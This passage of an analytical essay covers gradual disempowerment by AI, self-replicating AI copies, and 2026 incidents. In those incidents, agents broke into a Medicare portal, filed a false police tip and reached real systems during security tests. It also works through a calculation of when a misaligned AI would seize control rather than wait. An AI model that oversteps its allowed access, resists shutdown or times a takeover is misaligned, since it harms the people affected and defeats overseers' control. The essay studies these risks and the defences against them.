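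Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about ownership with an example from Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs, because new wealth grew faster than old wealth. Suppose a family owns 1% of a country's wealth and earns 5% a year on it, while total wealth grows by 20% a year. After 20 years the family is 2.7 times as rich, but its share has fallen to about 0.07%.

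Modern investors can avoid the aristocrats' mistake by buying shares in every listed company, so that their wealth grows with the market. But many people own few shares or none, and would have only a pension or a government payment. Those who own shares gain influence only if they understand the choices well enough to vote on them. Shareholders who ask an AI system which of two AI-written plans to support still have the right to vote, but they make little of the decision themselves.

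Votes are probably the stronger protection. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies can still lose an election, and a majority could vote to tax those companies or limit what they do. But politicians might rely on AI for advice on what the law is, what to propose and how to word it, while the public gets its news from similar systems. That would slowly weaken elections, especially in countries where courts and newspapers are already weak. The example of pensioners is also less reassuring than it looks, because pensioners live among working relatives whom the state still needs.

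### Honest advisers for everyone

AI systems aligned with individual people could warn those people about what was happening and defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar AI delegates, which would represent people faithfully and keep pace with automated business. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also offers a way for humanity to keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

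Honest advice can't remove competition, however. An honest adviser would tell the wholesaler to automate its buying, because otherwise it will go out of business. Every other wholesaler would get the same advice, and all of it would be correct. Good advisers might still help by making agreements easier. They could find out what thousands of firms or voters would accept, draft a common rule and check that everyone keeps it. This is more likely to be enough if the main obstacle is the difficulty of reaching an agreement than if it is a real conflict of interest, such as the one between two rival armies.

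People may also prefer an adviser that flatters them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, tested a preference model, which companies use in training to score an assistant's answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, such as a direct verdict on a moral question that the user should settle. Choosing the answer the model scored highest, from up to 32 options, did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or substantially increase it. Ordinary training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness may therefore not produce an adviser that protects users from disempowerment unless developers aim for one.

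### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reason to expect people will always have work. Even if AI is better at everything, it can't do everything at once, so it makes sense to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't say how much the work will pay. If an AI system costs *c* dollars an hour to use and does as much of a job as *k* people, no employer will pay a person more than

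*c* / *k*

dollars an hour for that job. If *k* is 10 and the system costs $1 an hour, the limit is 10 cents. People would keep their comparative advantage and be unable to live on it.

The outcome then depends on how scarce computing power is. If chips are so scarce that an hour of AI time could earn $500 in drug research, using that hour for care work means forgoing $500, and the limit on a carer's wage rises to $50. Building more data centres would lower that limit again. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. High early wages would therefore be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

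The limit doesn't apply where customers want a person, as they may with a priest, athlete or nurse. Such jobs could provide good incomes for many people, but they would give workers less leverage than running a power station does, because a strike by athletes doesn't stop anything a government or company needs to survive.

### Slow and governable adoption

The best-known argument against alarm is that new technology takes a long time to change an economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains that before a new ability affects the economy, somebody has to build a product, companies have to reorganise their work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to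 use this time to build resilience, the ability to absorb and correct unexpected harm. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that this approach also applies to diffuse risks, a point they had not made clear enough at first.

So far, AI seems to add too little for a company that keeps its staff to be at much of a disadvantage. Columbia SIPA reports that 88% of organisations use AI in some way but 81% have seen no measurable impact on their results. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, companies put their productivity gain from AI in 2025 at only 1.8%.

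These figures describe past models, and AI has improved greatly since 2025. According to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), MIT researchers expect AI to reach success rates of 80% to 95% on most of the tasks they studied by 2029, at a minimally sufficient quality. They describe the change as gradual, which gives workers more time to adapt than a sudden change would. Adoption has also been much faster than average in some places, most of all at the AI companies.

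Kulveit and colleagues' argument is compatible with slow adoption, since they never claimed that the process would be fast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that a change can be gradual and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Good government during the slow years would contradict the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can learn to manage AI as they have managed earlier technologies, but Kulveit and colleagues think those institutions will themselves change as officials come to rely on AI and governments come to rely on the revenue it brings. A slow transition would leave time for institutions to learn and also for this reliance to grow.

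### What researchers have observed so far

Armstrong and Shah studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where companies used generative AI, workers increasingly supervised a process instead of carrying it out. One insurer, for example, planned to have field agents check what an AI system had put together instead of searching through documents themselves. Many companies also switched from building their own AI tools to buying them, which concentrated expertise among the suppliers.

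The argument predicts this kind of change at an early stage, but it falls well short of a loss of influence. A supervisor can have more control than the worker they replaced, as the operator of a nuclear power station does. Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs and no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. They also found that managers chose to use similar tools in very different ways, which is evidence against the idea that competition leaves them no choice.

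The study could easily have missed the competitive effect, however, because the companies were mostly large and long established. Armstrong and Shah note that a transformation might come from new companies that work in a completely different way. They also report that software firms have slowed their hiring of junior staff, but they can't tell whether AI has replaced the work or employers only expect it to. If employers are acting on that expectation, the slowdown would be a small case of anticipatory disinvestment.

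Sharma and colleagues studied individuals, using Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values. The table gives some of the rates and what they would mean for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

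| Finding | Share of conversations | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the people who leave ratings may have changed.

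Users rated conversations with this potential more favorably than average, except when they showed signs of regretting what they had done. This matters to the argument about competition because a company that follows its ratings could end up selling more of what weakens its customers. But people also like advice that does them good, and the ratings don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer.

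These conversations are a long way from gradual disempowerment. Somebody who lets Claude write a break-up message has lost nothing as a worker, voter or owner. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, suggest that the two could be connected through work. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win while expressing values that their human members don't hold, important work could drift away from what people want. Nobody has tested this, and it would be hard to test with Claude.ai data because the conversations that raised the most concern were mostly about people's private lives.

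## Would people notice in time, and could they reverse it?

People would probably notice agents that break rules, though often months late. They could more easily miss a handover in which every agent does as it should while the people who once did the work forget how. Reversing such a handover would get slower and more expensive each year, and no event would mark when it became too late. Researchers disagree about whether a gradual handover would stay gradual or end in a sudden breakdown or a seizure of power.

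### Small harms and a final shock

Philosophers usually picture an existential catastrophe, one that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, as a single event. Toby Ord wrote that it must be "the decisive moment of human history". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

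Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which society faces several problems, none of which threatens civilisation by itself. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts, and governments watch their citizens closely. Criminals build botnets from household devices and use them to attack power grids, a little more effectively each time.

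Then a coordinated attack cuts the power on three continents. AI had already made financial markets unstable, and now they collapse and riots follow. People who no longer believe official statements hinder the recovery. Countries busy with their own emergencies can't organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Erosion can make ordinary shocks dangerous by lowering a society's chance of recovering from them. For a rough calculation, suppose one serious shock arrives each year. A society that recovers from 99% of such shocks has about a 10% chance of collapsing within ten years. If erosion lowers its recovery rate to 90%, that chance rises to about 65%, even though the shocks are no worse. If the society did collapse, people would probably blame the last shock rather than the erosion.

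One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel quickly. But most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the damage is permanent. Connections also let undamaged regions send help.

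A blackout on three continents would stop most of the data centres there within days, so AI systems would lose the infrastructure along with everyone else. The scenario therefore explains how accumulated harm could ruin a society, but not how AI could come to run one. Its mechanism still applies to both cases, because people can lose the ability to recover long before they need it.

### When a change becomes irreversible

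People could in principle undo almost any handover to AI, so it makes sense to define irreversibility by cost and time. The cost of going back is roughly

cost of reversal = cost of rebuilding + harm per day × days of interruption

A change is irreversible in practice once reversing it would cost more than people will pay, or would interrupt a service for longer than they can manage without it. Suppose a city's water company uses AI to run its pumps and treatment plant, and each day without water costs the city $20 million. While the old operators still work there, they could take over in two days, at a cost of $40 million. If they have retired and new staff would need 200 days, the cost would be $4 billion. Even if the city could pay that, its residents could not live there without water for 200 days.

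The length of the interruption depends largely on how much skill people have kept. Suppose the human capacity to run a system falls by 20% a year, and people need 40% of the original capacity to take over again. They reach that limit after

ln 0.4 / ln 0.8 ≈ 4.1 years

| End of year | Capacity left | Lost during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20 points |
| 2 | 64% | 16 points |
| 3 | 51% | 13 points |
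| 4 | 41% | 10 points |
| 5 | 33% | 8 points |

Capacity drops below the limit about five weeks into the fifth year, but the system keeps running and nothing else happens that day. The fifth year's loss is also the smallest so far, so a manager who watched only the yearly change might think the problem was easing.

Both percentages are invented, but skills can fade this quickly. At four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI assistant. In the months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, a relative fall of about a fifth. This was not a randomised experiment, so something else may explain the fall.

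A company can reverse the loss even after crossing the limit, and the service need not stop if the AI system keeps working while people retrain. Suppose retraining raises capacity by 25% a year, which exactly undoes a year of loss. A company that noticed the problem at the end of year five could take over again after about eleven months, while one that noticed at the end of year ten would need about six years. This works only if enough experts remain to teach the others and the AI system keeps working properly while the company prepares to do without it.

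### The case for noticing

A gradual loss of control gives people more warnings than a sudden one, and more time to act on them. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France aircraft over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. This correction was easy to make because pilots had never left the cockpit.

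People can also react quickly to gradual damage that isn't confined to one industry. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on a treaty to protect the layer.

The public is also already paying attention to AI. OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, the data scientist Geoff Webb used those words to describe what the same systems could do for a malicious user. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes rising concern about unchecked agents and calls for more regulation.

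Noticing a problem isn't always enough to reverse it, however. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk with climate change, in which each emission seems minor. Scientists have warned about emissions for decades, but emissions kept rising for most of that time. Coal and oil were more expensive to give up than the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which were fairly cheap to replace. For a society that relied on AI for its electricity, payments and medicine, giving up AI would be more like giving up coal and oil.

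### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages released by the government. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

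OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there dealt with the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

The false police tip took almost as long to surface. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and on a Philadelphia police site it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

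A third incident went unnoticed for longer. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real organisation's system during a security test that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

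| Incident | Agent acted | Company knew | Affected party told | Longest known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 81 days |
| Opus 4.6 security test | January | August | By 9 September | About seven months or more |

In all three cases, the company that ran the agent discovered what had happened, and the affected organisation did not. The company had complete records of its agent's actions. Nobody would have such records for an ownerless copy on a hijacked machine, so a well-hidden replicator would probably take longer to discover than these cases did.

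Even complete records are hard to search. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, human review would have taken about 770,000 hours, or nearly 400 years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity, which is reassuring if Claude is good at recognising its own misbehaviour.

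These delays may overstate how long a harmful incident would stay hidden, because these incidents seem to have done little harm. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of that group of incidents as minimal. People would have noticed within hours if an agent had deleted patients' records. But an agent that quietly spreads or gathers resources has more in common with the harmless cases.

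How much a delay of 83 days matters depends on how fast the problem grows. In that time, a population of ownerless copies that doubled every month would grow nearly sevenfold. One that doubled every three days would multiply by about 200 million if nothing stopped it, so it would run out of machines to infect well before the delay ended. A workforce that loses 20% of its capacity each year would lose only about 5% over the same period.

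A three-month delay would therefore do little harm in a slow handover, but incidents like these wouldn't reveal one. They came to light because an agent did something it shouldn't have, but operators may lose their skills fastest when the agents do everything right and nobody has to step in.

### What the reactions changed

Some reactions were quick and specific. The UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), such access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. Anthropic has also built a program that looks for escape attempts in real time. When the program detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person,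 according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This could cut detection time from months to seconds, but only for agents on Anthropic's own machines.

The Australian government went further. By November it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. The prime minister had called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Such a large response to a small incident fits the argument that people would notice.

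The details of the response were less firm. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure had been inadequate, but recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* also concluded that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify novel incidents of this kind. The new laws would start in 2027 and might require companies to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

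None of these measures makes people less dependent on AI, and some could make them more so. PM&C recommends using more AI in cyber defence and continuing to encourage AI companies to do research and training in Australia, to gain leverage over them. Both may be sensible, since attackers will use AI too and a government has little influence over a company with no local operations. But each would also give Australia more to lose if it later reversed course.

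The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wanted to know who would test the models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

### Worms that outlasted their fixes

Computer worms provide some evidence about how long unwanted copies survive once people know how to remove them. In October 2008, about a month before the Conficker worm appeared, Microsoft released an update that fixed the flaw the worm used. Conficker still infected perhaps ten million Windows computers. Security companies and researchers then took over the web addresses that its copies checked for instructions, and the criminals behind the worm abandoned it.

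Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected. On these rough figures, infections halved about every 1.8 years. Researchers at Delft University of Technology found that national clean-up campaigns had no visible effect. Most owners had no reason to act, because their computers still worked.

The Mirai worm infected about 600,000 cameras, routers and other connected devices in 2016 by trying a list of about 60 factory-set passwords. Restarting a device removed the worm, but the device could be infected again within minutes unless its owner changed the password. Mirai's creators published its code that autumn and pleaded guilty the following year, and other criminals were still using versions of it in 2025.

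Conficker and Mirai are famous partly because they lasted, so we can't use them to estimate how often a new worm survives. The Witty worm infected about 12,000 machines in less than an hour in 2004, but it damaged their disks and died out within days. This history suggests that a worm can last for a decade or more if it gets established, leaves its hosts working and runs on machines that nobody maintains.

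Some of this would be harder for an AI replicator. It could run on far fewer devices than Mirai, which was a tiny program, and owners would be more likely to notice that a device had become slow or hot.

In other ways, an AI replicator would be harder to remove than Conficker. It could adapt, as the Toronto worm did, whereas Conficker's copies couldn't change their methods once they lost contact with their operators. Much of Conficker's decline probably came from people replacing old computers, which wouldn't eliminate a replicator that kept moving to new machines.

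On this evidence, an established AI replicator could plausibly remain a problem for years after people discover it. But people never came to rely on Conficker, so removing it took only effort and attention.

### Would a slow course stay slow?

In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a gradual process that ends in a sudden breakdown. Training may produce some AI systems that seek influence, because seeking influence often helps a system score well. Such systems behave well as long as people can correct them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few automated systems fail. Their failures put other systems in situations their training didn't cover, so those systems fail too. People can't contain the breakdown, because by then they depend on the systems that are failing.

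Shared models would make such a cascade much more likely. Suppose each of ten power companies has a 1% chance of losing its control software during a severe heatwave. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten companies lose their software in the same heatwave is one in 10^20. If all ten run the same model and would fail together because it mishandles that kind of heatwave, the chance is 1%.

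The cascade would be a decisive event, but the main cause of the loss would be the earlier decline in people's capacity to take over. In the earlier example, a company whose staff had kept 60% of their capacity could take over when the software failed, but one whose staff had kept 30% could not. Christiano also warns that people who are good at stopping small failures may get no medium-sized warnings before a very large failure. This concern could apply to measures such as Anthropic's real-time blocking, although letting small failures continue seems a poor way to address it.

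Others expect AI itself to end the slow period. They think a capable system whose goals conflict with people's would take control once it could, because waiting gives people time to discover or replace it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes one such scenario, in which AI helps build much stronger versions of itself, and a misaligned one then limits people's chances to monitor or contain it before it acts.

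Whether such a system would act early depends on what it gains by waiting. Suppose it has a 50% chance of success now and 60% in a year, and a 10% chance that its developer replaces it first. Waiting gives it a 0.9 × 60% = 54% chance, so waiting is better. If the chance of replacement is 25%, waiting gives it only 45%, so acting now is better. Developers replace their models every few months, which favours acting early unless the system expects its successors to share its goals. But if people keep handing over more control, the advantage of waiting grows each year, and eventually the system would already have the control it would otherwise have had to seize.

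Gradual disempowerment would not require AI systems to seize power, and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, considers it a high risk. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he estimated a 70% to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. This is a personal estimate, and Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine such odds.

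*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* combines the two dangers by dividing the future into two phases. On this account, people must first prevent a seizure of power, and they lose if they fail. If they succeed, they still have to find a stable arrangement in which they keep effective control while AI becomes more capable and competitive than they are in nearly every field.

These accounts differ in what people should expect to see before the end.

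| How the slow course ends | Likely signs beforehand | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A shock tips over a weakened society | Recovery takes longer after each disruption | Recovery times stay the same or shorten |
| Automated systems fail together | Small failures increasingly spread between companies that use the same models | Failures stay local even under stress |
| A capable AI seizes control | Systems behave better when they detect a test, and weaker ones make clumsy attempts to gain power | Highly capable systems pass up real opportunities that they believe nobody is watching |
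| Control passes without any event | Services run well while fewer people can run them or overrule the AI | People regularly take systems back and run them successfully |

The incidents of 2026 fit the third row only loosely. Agents got past restrictions and into other people's systems, but in the cases described here they were mostly trying to finish a task. Anthropic rated the form submissions and similar workarounds as much less severe than its earlier security incidents. The account in the third row is also hard to test, because a system hiding a plan to take power might leave no visible signs.

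If AI systems gain control without any distinct event, the change is even easier to miss, because its early signs look like success. A year without outages could mean that people have automated a service well, or that they can no longer run it themselves. They could find out which by switching the AI off for a day while the old operators are still there to switch it back on.

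## What would keep replication and infrastructure under human control?

No single measure would block all three routes. Good security and quick takedowns can limit ownerless copies, but they don't stop a company from handing its operations to AI. Trained staff and separate human controls can keep such a handover reversible, and laws on ownership and tax can help people keep their influence. As of late 2026, governments have passed some of the security rules but few of the others. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat the ability to self-replicate as a trigger for stricter safeguards.

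### Protecting private weights

A developer that keeps its weights private can prevent some ownerless copies by making the weights hard to steal. Anthropic (2026) still publishes the list of controls it planned in October 2024. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, and would need a colleague's approval and a hardware key. Researchers would use tools that never access the weights directly, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

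A developer can also limit how fast data leaves its network. At 100 megabits per second, a 10-terabyte model would take more than nine days to copy out, which gives staff time to notice. A model with 27 billion weights would take only 72 minutes, so the limit protects the largest models best.

These controls slow down research and may not stop the most capable attackers. The research organisation RAND describes a top security level meant to withstand such attackers, but found it "currently not possible" (quoted in Anthropic, 2026). AI agents working inside the company are a further problem because they have access, as employees do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded sophisticated insiders from its main security standard. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour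 by people and AI systems.

### Weights that anyone can download

Any effective restriction has to come before a model's weights are released, because the developer can't recall them afterwards. Anyone may have saved a copy, and the model runs without contacting the developer. Withdrawing the licence would deter companies that fear a lawsuit, but not criminals or ownerless agents. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

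The main argument for restricting open weights is that they can't be recalled if they turn out to be dangerous. Copies that run on open weights also have no provider that could cut them off. The main arguments against restrictions are that open models are cheap, outside researchers can study them, and a ban in one country wouldn't stop developers elsewhere. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

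Open weights also make a handover of operations easier to reverse. A water company that runs an open-weight model can keep using it if the supplier goes bankrupt or raises its prices. Restricting these models could reduce the risk from ownerless copies, but it could also make companies more dependent on a few suppliers.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they warned that removing the models later would take years and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They were worried about dependence on China rather than replication, and they also want the United States to build up its own open models, which would give replicators more models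 to choose from.

Delaying the release of open models may be more practical than banning it. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model six months ahead has a horizon about three times as long, and one a year ahead about ten times as long. A longer delay would give defenders with the newest models a bigger advantage over copies running on open ones, but only if developers in other countries waited too.

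### Identity checks at compute providers

AI copies need accounts to rent machines. Identity checks make accounts harder for an ownerless agent to get, because they tie each account to a person or company that a court can hold responsible. These checks stopped every model in the UK institute's tests, though they may be weaker now.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training very large models. The department had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. A rule for large customers would miss most replicators, since a capable open-weight model can run on a single rented processor.

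Checking every customer would catch more agents but inconvenience many people. Suppose a provider gets a million new customers a month, ten of them AI agents. If its check catches 90% of agents but wrongly flags 1% of people, the check would flag about 10,000 people each month to catch nine agents.

However, a measure doesn't have to catch every agent to stop a population from growing. In the earlier example, with a reproduction number of 1.16, preventing 14% of new copies would bring the number below one. If the reproduction number were 2.6, about 62% of new copies would have to be prevented. Two independent measures could achieve that if each prevented 40% of new copies, because 2.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.94.

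### Safer devices and coordinated takedowns

Some governments already regulate the security of household devices. Since April 2024, Britain has banned universal factory-set passwords on connected consumer products and required manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix security flaws for a set period. Manufacturers will probably pass some of the cost of complying on to buyers.

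Such laws take years to work fully because they apply to new products. If people replace one-sixth of their devices each year, about two-thirds of the old ones will still be in use two years after the law takes effect. Off-brand television boxes are especially hard to regulate because the seller may be a small importer that soon disappears.

Coordinated takedowns can remove copies that have already spread. In 2021, police used the Emotet botnet's own update system to send infected computers a program that disabled the malware. AI copies without an owner might not accept updates from anyone, but takedowns don't always need a central server to target. In 2014, police and security companies disrupted GameOver Zeus, a botnet whose machines passed instructions to one another.

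Disabling every copy is necessary only to end an outbreak at once, although *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* argues that defenders would have to do it. A takedown takes a lot of staff time because police, cloud companies and internet providers in many countries have to act together. Police in many places have the legal powers, but they developed their methods against criminals' botnets, not against agents that can change their approach during a takedown.

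### Separate control of keys, money and power

A company that lets an agent run its operations can make sure that people are still able to stop it. It can store emergency credentials offline, in a device that takes two people to unlock. It can set the agent's spending limit at the bank instead of in software that the agent can edit. It can also give on-site staff a power switch that works without the network.

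The main drawback of these controls is delay. If two people have to approve every large contract, the agent can't buy cheap capacity at three in the morning. Companies already use similar controls for payments and sensitive data, so they wouldn't have to invent much. But few laws require such controls for AI agents. The controls also only let people stop an agent, and somebody still has to do its work afterwards.

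### Practising without AI

In December 2015, attackers took over control software at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

Regular drills would preserve the same ability in services that AI runs. Suppose the water company from the earlier example paid 50 trained operators $100,000 a year each, or $5 million in total, and had them run the plant by hand for two weeks every year. Without these operators, taking over from the AI would cost $4 billion instead of $40 million. Keeping them is worthwhile if the chance of needing them in any year is above about one in 800.

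Most of the harm in that example falls on the city, so a private water company might save on salaries and leave residents with the risk. This is the best argument for making drills compulsory. Drills can cause accidents, but operators can limit the risk by starting with one pump or choosing a day when demand is low.

Existing law covers only part of this. Since January 2025, EU financial firms have had to plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier. The EU's AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk AI systems, including safety components in water and electricity supply, can interrupt them, but the EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest. Neither law clearly requires a company to run its service for a day without AI.

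### Systems that accept shutdown

Developers can also try to train models not to resist being switched off. Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft would require models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

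Such a priority would settle the conflict in Zhang and colleagues' termination tests. An operator could sign shutdown orders with a cryptographic key that the agent doesn't hold, so that the agent can recognise a real one. The drawback is some lost service when people stop the agent by mistake.

Training might fail in unfamiliar situations, and anyone can remove it from a model with open weights. It also can't help if people are afraid to use the switch, so drills would still be necessary.

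### Ownership, tax and influence

No major legal system lets an AI system own property in its own name. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. An AI could still control property through a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US law might allow a company with no human members, run by software under its founding agreement. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, though that director could sign whatever an AI system recommended.

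Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want to give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. They argue that AI systems with these rights would have more to gain from cooperating with people than from fighting them. This argument is reasonable for a sudden seizure of power but less reassuring for a gradual one, because AI systems could use the same rights to accumulate wealth that people no longer controlled.

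Taxes and shared ownership could give people an income that doesn't depend on their work. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and a government could set up a similar fund with shares in AI companies. Governments already tax profits, but such funds and special taxes on AI are mostly proposals. High taxes might drive companies abroad. A dividend also protects people's income better than their influence, unless they can affect how the fund votes its shares.

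Governments could also measure whether people are losing influence. Many already publish labour's share of national income and the share of tax that comes from wages. They could add the rate at which officials reject an AI system's advice, but a fall in that rate might mean either that the advice has improved or that officials are paying less attention. To find out which, an auditor could plant known mistakes in the advice and count how many the officials catch. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by adding fake images of weapons to baggage scans. If officials caught only 20 of 100 planted mistakes, their approval would be weak evidence that the advice was sound. These audits would be cheap, but no government generally requires them for officials who use AI.

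### Replication in company policies

In 2023, Anthropic made autonomous replication a threshold in its safety policy. A model that reached it would have needed ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections against misuse and theft. In October 2024, the company replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but not trigger the safeguards automatically.

By 2025, Anthropic's checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic saw this ability as an early sign of systems that might earn money and use it to run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations". It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the thresholds in the July version include neither the checkpoint nor a threshold for replication.

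Anthropic explained the 2024 change in two sentences of the policy's changelog, without evidence. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had then concluded that the abilities it first considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards. A critic writing in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* nevertheless complained that the company had not explained the change.

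Anthropic gave general reasons for the 2026 rewrite, none specific to replication. It said that it had struggled to tell whether models had passed preset thresholds, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in this case affecting a safety policy.

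Dropping the threshold looks badly timed, because Palisade published its replication tests about ten weeks after the rewrite and the best public models now have time horizons well beyond eight hours. In Anthropic's defence, it had applied ASL-3 safeguards to its relevant models since May 2025 because of biological and chemical risks. The current policy also has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage organisations that rely on them, though this covers agents inside an AI company better than copies running on hijacked television boxes.

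OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) made a similar change. It moved autonomous replication from its tracked categories, where a dangerous result requires safeguards before release, to its research categories, where the company studies the risk further. OpenAI judged that the descriptions of how replication could cause severe harm were not yet mature enough.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual loss of control fits the last criterion badly because people can undo each step for years, and once they can't, it is too late to add safeguards. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication also excludes cases that depend on capabilities the company tracks separately, so an agent that spreads by hacking might count as a cybersecurity risk instead.

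### Red lines and legislation

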